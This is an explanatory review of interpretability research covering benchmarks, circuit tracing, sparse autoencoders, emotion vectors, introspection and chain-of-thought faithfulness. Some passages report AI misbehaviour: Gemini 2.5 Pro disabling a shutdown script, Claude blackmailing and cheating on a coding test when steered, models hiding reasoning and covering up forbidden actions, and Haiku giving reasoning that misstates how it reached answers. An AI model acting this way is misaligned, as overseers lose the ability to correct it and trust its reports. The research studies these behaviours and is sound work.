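Researchers often introduced a new method with its own test, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides a shared set of tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours given in the prompt, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and some of the test data is private.

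For circuits, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is a logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been replaced with its value from a different prompt or otherwise ablated. If m is 5 for the model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4.2 for the circuit under test, f is 0.8. The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so a method can't win just because its users chose a convenient size.

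It then computes two scores, because researchers want circuits for different reasons. The first is the area under the curve of f, which rewards circuits that perform well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the model's performance. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit, might have an f of 1.2. This improves the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second.

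The best circuits came from attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. A second track tests how well methods locate a particular concept in an activation. Distributed alignment search did best on this track. It uses labelled examples to find directions that change the answer as expected when researchers swap them between runs. SAE features did no better than the untransformed entries of the activation vector. Their loss to distributed alignment search is unsurprising because SAEs are trained without labels, but their failure to improve on the raw entries is a more serious problem.

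The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, which lets them check individual edges. For the ordinary models, they can measure only the circuit's effect on the output, so both halves of the four-unit XOR network would receive perfect faithfulness scores.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark later that year. Entrants found better circuits by combining methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. In the concept track, nonlinear methods substantially improved results. But more flexible methods can more easily fit the data by accident, so these improvements are weaker evidence about how the model represents a concept than they may appear.

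### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the right features by running it on artificial activations generated from features they chose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this and found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. However, the artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter.

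Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a real model instead. Its task was greater-than, which was also used to test ACDC, and its prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model to see whether an attribution graph would show something similar.

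It did in broad outline. The graph connected the "11" in "1711" to features that promote larger numbers. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" was most active before later years in texts full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Someone reading those examples would naturally label it "greater than".

Goodfire then varied the starting year and measured which answers the feature directly promoted. It mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, and could promote "62" even when the war began in 1790. A second feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, although its top examples covered a wider range of numbers. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, but still ranked 14th of 137 in influence.

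These features might perform the comparison only in combination, in which case measuring them separately would be misleading. Or the transcoder might have split a general mechanism into special cases. We can't tell which is true from Goodfire's results, because it selected the features using a single prompt and reports no interventions on them. But the results do show that a label based on top examples can misdescribe a feature's direct effect, even in a graph that looks right.

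### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the circuits themselves easier to check. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many of those places.

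The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

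1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key to find the opening mark and the second's as a value to copy its type.
3. The copied value raises the logit of the matching mark.

Keeping only the circuits preserved performance across the tasks, so the circuits were sufficient. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were also necessary. Neither half of the four-unit XOR network would pass the second test, because the other half would still compute XOR.

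Researchers used another circuit to correctly predict a mistake, which is strong evidence for their explanation. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the model closes two lists when the average is above 0.15. With two open brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both lists. After 40 tokens, the average has fallen to 0.05, so the model would close only one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

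They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some nodes also had other meanings elsewhere in the training text. A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights had their own explanations, which was not true of dense models. However, one weight can do different things in different circuits.

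The main drawback is reduced capability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe the models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and don't expect them to match the best dense models.

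Researchers have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. The results are preliminary. If the translation is inexact, a circuit in the sparse model may not describe the dense one, much as a transcoder's features may not describe the MLP it replaces.

### Can sparse autoencoders beat a simple probe?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

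They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. The results went the other way:

| Input to the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Full activation | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
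| The SAE's reconstruction of the activation | Significantly worse than the full activation on unfamiliar prompts |

Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The last row suggests that the SAEs discarded information about harmful intent. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the ordinary probe may combine many related ones. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

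The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Their features had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, and the researchers removed those differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probes might have learned to rely on the formatting.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help when a concept is difficult to detect. SAE probes beat standard methods on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger baseline. In an earlier success, ablating gender-related features helped a classifier tell professors from nurses, but deleting gendered words from the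 text also works well.

Defenders of SAEs reply that classification is the wrong test, because a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an SAE can reveal a concept nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues largely agree and still recommend SAEs for exploring mysterious failures. But SAEs should be compared with baselines on discovery too, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose poor data and accidental patterns.

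### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

After these results, Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues there announced a broader shift away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with what they and others had achieved that way. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour the team now cared about, such as large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study safety questions that had once been hypothetical.

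They now start from a safety goal and choose a "proxy task" to measure their progress towards it, such as uncovering a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. They try the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning, without examining its activations, and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

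Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

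Lindsey first cites urgent needs, not disappointing progress. Models increasingly reason without writing out the steps, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they need methods that work on current models.

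### The case for basic reverse-engineering

*the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that if interpretability methods must always compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, even if it explains little. A related objection is that scientists often can't tell in advance what a discovery will be good for.

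The field's history offers some evidence that basic interpretability research can lead to practical improvements. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. The researchers who found induction heads were trying to understand how transformers complete repeated sequences. Several such examples don't show that basic research is the best use of another researcher's time, but they are a reason not to judge it only by immediate results.

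Complete reverse-engineering may also be more feasible than it looked in 2025. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, has defended that goal, and his circuits are examples of thoroughly tested explanations. Cammarata's claims about readable neurons would also help if they hold up, although thezvi concludes that they don't mean interpretability will soon be solved.

Basic work also matters for monitoring. A probe or verbaliser can be accurate on every case its makers tested and still fail on a new kind of model or deception. Knowing the mechanism it depends on would give researchers some idea of when it will fail, as the bracket circuit did for long lists. Nanda's team thinks too many researchers are doing ambitious reverse-engineering and that most of those choosing a new project should pick something more practical, but it doesn't want the ambitious work to stop.

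## Do models have internal features about themselves?

A model's training text includes writing about language models, from which it can learn that it is an AI, which company built it and how many layers it has. It can store these facts much as it stores facts about Paris. If engineers then removed a layer, the model would probably still give the old number. By contrast, if a model has access to a current state, its answer about that state depends on what the network is computing at that moment.

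In a middle case, a feature may track something about the model's own condition and affect its behavior, but have little effect on its statements about itself. A label such as "AI" or "sadness" is therefore not enough to show what kind of self-knowledge, if any, a feature provides.

### Features that respond to questions about Claude

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?" and listed the SAE features that responded most strongly, leaving out those that also responded to "What is the weather today?" The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts and souls, being trapped, service workers doing their jobs, AI systems that become self-aware and threaten humanity, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it.

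The researchers concluded that Claude's representation of itself draws on common tropes about AI, and they warned against inferring malice or consciousness from it. A feature for dangerous AI may be active because Claude is about to explain that its training made it harmless, and a feature for emotions may be active because Claude is about to deny having any. The weather question is also a weak control, because comparing against it removes features that respond to any question in a chat but not those that respond to AI as a topic. Asking how a robot in a novel feels might activate many of the same features.

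### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some features seem to track the model's own abilities. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether the model answers a question or declines. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress that default. Haiku therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about the invented name Michael Batkin. Weakening the features for known answers made Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and strengthening them made it invent a sport for Batkin.

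In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE feature, they then computed

score = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

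A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, then found a feature for known names by reversing the subtraction. The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and the made-up song title "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

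Next, they steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse to answer nearly every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature changed the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. These interventions were very strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

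The mechanism works partly through attention. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the heads that retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name, even when the model knew the name.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew each name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved the answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. The model has an internal signal that separates known from unknown names well, but its explicit answers reflect that signal poorly.

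These features are evidence of only a limited kind of self-knowledge. They track whether a name is familiar, and a model can usually, but not always, recall facts about a familiar name. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. An outsider could also use fame alone to predict much of which names are known or unknown to a model, so the features are weak evidence that models have privileged access to their own knowledge.

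Ferrando and colleagues found a second feature in an earlier Gemma chat model. It predicted whether the model's answer would be wrong, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements like "the cause of the fire is still under investigation." The model may be using a general concept of missing information to represent gaps in its own knowledge.

### Emotion concepts

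The same question about general concepts arises with emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. For each of 171 emotion words, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms.
2. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token.
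3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions.
4. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties of the text, they projected out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user who has taken Tylenol says they feel great and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams activated the "terrified" vector more strongly in later layers, although the user expressed no fear.

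The researchers then steered the model by adding these vectors, each 5% as long as a typical residual-stream vector. One test was a version of the blackmail scenario used on other Claude models. Another was a coding task with a speed test so strict that the model could pass only by exploiting a pattern in the test data.

| Vector | Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
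| Desperate | Blackmail | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | Blackmail | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Desperate | Cheating on the coding task | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Calm | Cheating on the coding task | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Steering also changed stated preferences. When Claude chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector while it read an activity's description made it choose that activity more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose that activity less often.

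Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding the "loving" vector made Claude more likely to encourage a user who believed his paintings predicted the future. When the "desperate" vector led Claude to cheat on the coding task, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so a state can change what a model does without appearing in the text.

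Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" but don't infer that Claude feels anything. The vectors came from stories about fictional characters, and they respond to the emotions of users and characters as well as those of the assistant. The model has separate representations for the current speaker and the other speaker, but it uses them for any two people in a dialogue. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting mood. One probe for such a mood did well on test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

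These findings make the vectors poor evidence for feelings, but they don't rule feelings out. The researchers say their methods might have missed a persistent state or one specific to the assistant.

### Asking a model to rate its state

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether models can report any emotions they represent, using eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity and applied them to 100 ten-turn conversations per model. At each turn, they also asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of how happy it was "right now", and then removed the question from the conversation.

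The ratings barely reflected the probe readings taken before the question. The two were significantly positively associated in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those 13 the probe explained an average of 2% of the variation in ratings. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings rose.

Readings taken just before the model answered were more closely related to the ratings. They explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings for the 19 combinations with a significant positive association. Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models use these directions when they answer.

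But asking the question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the model's last reply. Each rating was also usually more closely associated with another state's probe than with its own. A rating may therefore depend on an internal state that the question helped create, and reveal little about the state before the question was asked. All eight models were small by 2026 standards, but neither problem was less severe in the larger ones.

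### The assistant as a character

A model's statements about itself also depend on the character it is playing. During pretraining, a model learns to continue texts by many kinds of speakers, and later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found that this character is a blend of character types the model learned in pretraining. Later training seems to move the model to one region of an existing space of personas.

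Templeton and colleagues found one feature that may help maintain the assistant character. In ordinary text, it responds to dialogue and to assistants. When they set the feature to a large negative value and asked Claude who it was, Claude called itself "a person who is here to help you" instead of describing itself as an AI made by Anthropic.

A preliminary study in Anthropic's August 2025 *Circuits Updates* traced what happens when a prompt replaces the default character. The prompt told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know, although it gives the correct answer, 3√3, without that instruction. In the attribution graph, features for preschool children led to features for role-playing a child, which strengthened an "I don't know" feature. Tripling the activation of a feature for children's speech also made Haiku say it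 was five years old.

Although "I don't know" normally describes the speaker's own knowledge, here it described a fictional child's. Someone who saw only the answer and the active "I don't know" feature could have wrongly concluded that Haiku itself lacked the knowledge.

### Steering claims of experience

The influence of character matters most when a model claims to have experiences, which nobody can check. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, and the models described one in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the seven almost never did so after control prompts, but Claude 4 Opus claimed experience in every trial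 even without a preparatory prompt.

The researchers then steered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by suppressing or strengthening SAE features whose labels mentioned deception or role-play, two to four at a time. After the same preparatory prompt, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told the model to answer honestly. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them strengthened.

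Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, strengthening role-play features should have produced more such claims. They suggest that the denials may be the performance instead, since developers train models to deny being conscious. They support this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them strengthened. But the gap could arise because strengthening the features made answers worse, not because suppressing them made the model more honest.

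Suppressing the features may instead weaken the assistant character and its standard disclaimers. The model may then fall back on patterns from human writing, in which people who say "I" normally have experiences. The claim to be "a person" shows that weakening a feature tied to the assistant can make the model say something false about itself. The labels don't rule this out, because they are a poor guide to how a feature affects the output. A feature labelled "roleplay" might help maintain the assistant character.

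Steering may also affect style. The preparatory prompt encourages intense, present-tense prose about attention, and the features might determine whether the model keeps writing that way or stops to give a disclaimer. Steering produced no claims of experience after the control prompts. This is evidence against a general tendency to answer "yes", but we would also expect it if the features affected only whether the model kept up that style. Berg and colleagues also found little systematic change in how the model handled violent, sexual or other restricted content, which makes a general loosening of its safety training less likely, though they don't rule out a partial one.

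They also acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without internally representing this as role-play. Deception features would then have nothing to detect, so steering them could affect a sincere report of experience and an unwitting imitation in the same way.

Steering results are easier to interpret when researchers know the truth. Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although the word was still in its context. When they strengthened a feature for openness and honesty, Claude answered accurately instead, and when they strengthened one for internal conflict, it revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Steering can therefore correct a model's false statement about itself, but the researchers could tell only because they could see the word. Concept injection allows a similar check for internal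 states, because researchers know which concept they added.

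## Does a model's explanation of its own reasoning match its circuits?

In the best-known comparison of a model's explanation of its reasoning with its attribution graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the answer, 95. To work out what each feature represented, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which ones activated it. Some features responded to a range of totals, others only to certain last digits. In the graph, these formed two main paths:

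| Step | Path for the size of the sum | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is roughly 36, the other roughly 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they do. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate can be off by up to 4 and still pick out the right number. (A further path has a precision between these two.)

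The features in the "combine" row work like entries in a memorised addition table, and the model can't do without some such step. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so the two numbers contribute to it separately. For any feature, then,

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, and the feature is active whenever that input is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two problems have a positive total. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, because they use the same four contributions, so the feature must also be active for at least one of those problems. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model first has to recognise particular combinations.

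Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing groups of features, which means setting them to the negative of their normal activation. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the exact errors are hard to interpret. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the estimate and did not affect the last-digit path.

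Haiku uses the same table entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 can be calculated as 1959 + 36 = 1995, which is the year Haiku predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

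Work on other models also suggests that they add by methods unlike the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them with an algorithm the paper calls "Clock". In a simplified version for the last digit, each unit is 36 degrees, so ten units make a full circle. The digits 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540 degrees. That is the same position as 180 degrees, or the digit 5. Goodfire reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, all in one forward pass.

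### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for the sum in one word and, after it output 95, asked how it had got there. Its explanation was the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the answer 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku had not switched to the school method.

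The explanation is partly right, because Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9. But in school addition the tens digit depends on the carry, while Haiku's size estimate doesn't depend on the last-digit path. When the researchers disrupted that path, the estimate stayed mostly intact.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and neither process required the explanation to match the method.

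A learned description also explains Haiku's statement more simply than self-observation does. The question and answer were already in the conversation when Haiku explained itself, so anyone who knows school arithmetic could have written the same explanation without access to Haiku's activations. If Haiku were observing its own computation, we'd expect it to mention a rough estimate.

The graph traces only the answer, so this account of where the explanation came from is an inference. A more direct test would be to disrupt one of the paths in a way that leaves the answer at 95, then ask Haiku again how it got the answer. If it still said that it had carried the 1, that would show that its explanation doesn't depend on how it added.

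### When the reasoning comes before the answer

Haiku explained the sum after answering, but models often write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. The model can use earlier steps to produce later ones, so a written step can be part of the computation as well as a description of it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three such cases in Haiku. In one, Haiku had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root was 0.8, and the graph showed it finding the square root of 64, so it had computed the step it stated. Another problem used the cosine of 23,423 instead of the square root. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so it had apparently guessed.

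In the last case, the user gave Haiku the same cosine problem but added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. According to the graph, Haiku got the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer to find a number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

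A common way to test written reasoning is to corrupt or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. This test could miss the problem in the last case, because Haiku may well have used the 0.8 to produce its final answer. Changing the 0.8 could then change the answer, even though Haiku did not get it from a cosine. The graph helps because it shows where the number came from. It is weaker evidence when it shows no sign of a computation, as for the guessed cosine, because its error nodes can hide part of a computation.

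Three chosen examples can't show how often this happens. Behavioural studies measure something related by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, the model evidently used it, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, mentioned the hint in less than half of such cases. The rate may differ for newer models. These tests also don't show how a model used a hint that it didn't mention.

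### Can a circuit expose unfaithful reasoning?

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to automate the comparison between written reasoning and circuits. Their detector takes a chain of thought from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and works sentence by sentence:

1. It selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed.
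2. It traces a small attribution graph for those tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a vector.
3. It makes a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations in layer 15 and passing the result through a small trained network.
4. It links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measures how far apart the two networks are. A distance above a threshold counts as unfaithful.

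Tracing only selected tokens cut the number of tokens traced by 62% to 69% and roughly halved peak memory. An earlier circuit-based detector ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

The detector matched people's labels of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful 69% of the time for logic questions, 78% for factual questions, and 77% to 78% for algebra and biology. A language model that judged only the written text scored 53% on logic, 61% on facts, and 70% to 74% on the other two. When Shen and colleagues removed the network that encodes the circuits, the detector's accuracy fell to between 60% and 71%. The circuits therefore seem to add useful information.

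It is less clear that the detector measures a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it computed. The second vector comes from the model's own activations, so the detector compares two internal representations rather than a circuit and a text. Training also shapes the distance. If s is the distance, y is 1 for reasoning labelled unfaithful and 0 otherwise, and m is a chosen margin, the loss for one example is

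(1 − y)s + y · max(0, m − s)

With m = 1, unfaithful reasoning at a distance of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, so training increases the distance. A large distance may therefore mean only that the example resembles others that people labelled unfaithful. The labellers could not see the model's computation either, and relied on signs in the text, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. The detector also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects. We would expect better transfer if it had learned to detect a general mismatch between text and computation.

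### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model's self-explanations can fail because it lacks access to its own computation, or because it has access but has never learned to describe that computation. In self-prediction studies, researchers ask a model what it would do and compare its prediction with what it does, so the model doesn't need to describe its computation.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict simple properties of the answers they would give to imagined prompts, such as the second character. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same facts. The second model should have done equally well if those facts contained all the useful information, but the first model predicted itself better. It still predicted itself accurately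 after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

This is evidence of privileged access, but a model could succeed without observing anything about itself. It might begin to compute the answer it would give and then report one character of that answer. This self-simulation gives it an advantage over a different model, but no information about how it arrives at the answer.

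Similarity between models complicates the comparison. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models know their own grammar. They asked a model which of two sentences was better and measured which one it assigned the higher probability. For example, suppose model A's stated judgments correlate at 0.6 with its own probabilities and at 0.3 with those of an unrelated model. This gap is not evidence of self-knowledge if the judgments also correlate at 0.6 with the probabilities of a near-twin of A, because they then contain nothing specific to A. Song and colleagues found something close to this. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) write in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage.

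The two results don't directly contradict each other. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song and colleagues prompted models without that training and asked a different kind of question. Binder's comparison would be more convincing if the second model were nearly identical to the first.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan think a causal link between the internal state and the report is enough. They discuss a model that estimates its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues reply that a model can estimate its temperature by reading its own text, as an outsider could, so they also require privileged access.

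### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Another approach is to train a model to have a new disposition and then ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without any description of it. Some of the models could then describe the behaviour. They were not just repeating a sentence from their training data, but the same training might have taught a model to choose risky options and, separately, to describe itself as bold.

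Atkinson and colleagues looked inside a model to see whether behaviour and report have a shared cause. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences about five properties of some kind of object. Suppose Prometheus, choosing hotels, gives noise a weight of −100 and room size a weight of 40. Hotel A is quieter than hotel B by 20% of the possible range but smaller by 30%. The difference in value is

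(−100)(−0.2) + (40)(−0.3) = 20 − 12 = 8

so the correct choice is A. The training data contained only choices, never weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each property.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reported weights with weights inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|
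| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Accurate reports thus appeared well after accurate choices, with no training on reports. The preferences were random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense, and it could not read its earlier choices because the reports came in a separate conversation. None of the smaller Qwen3 models recovered accurate reports under the same training. The 14-billion-parameter model's reports became markedly more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for later layers to use it in a report.

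To compare the mechanisms, they added small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to both versions of the large model. Each adapter learned one new character. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choices and how much to reports. The two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the 32 with inaccurate ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

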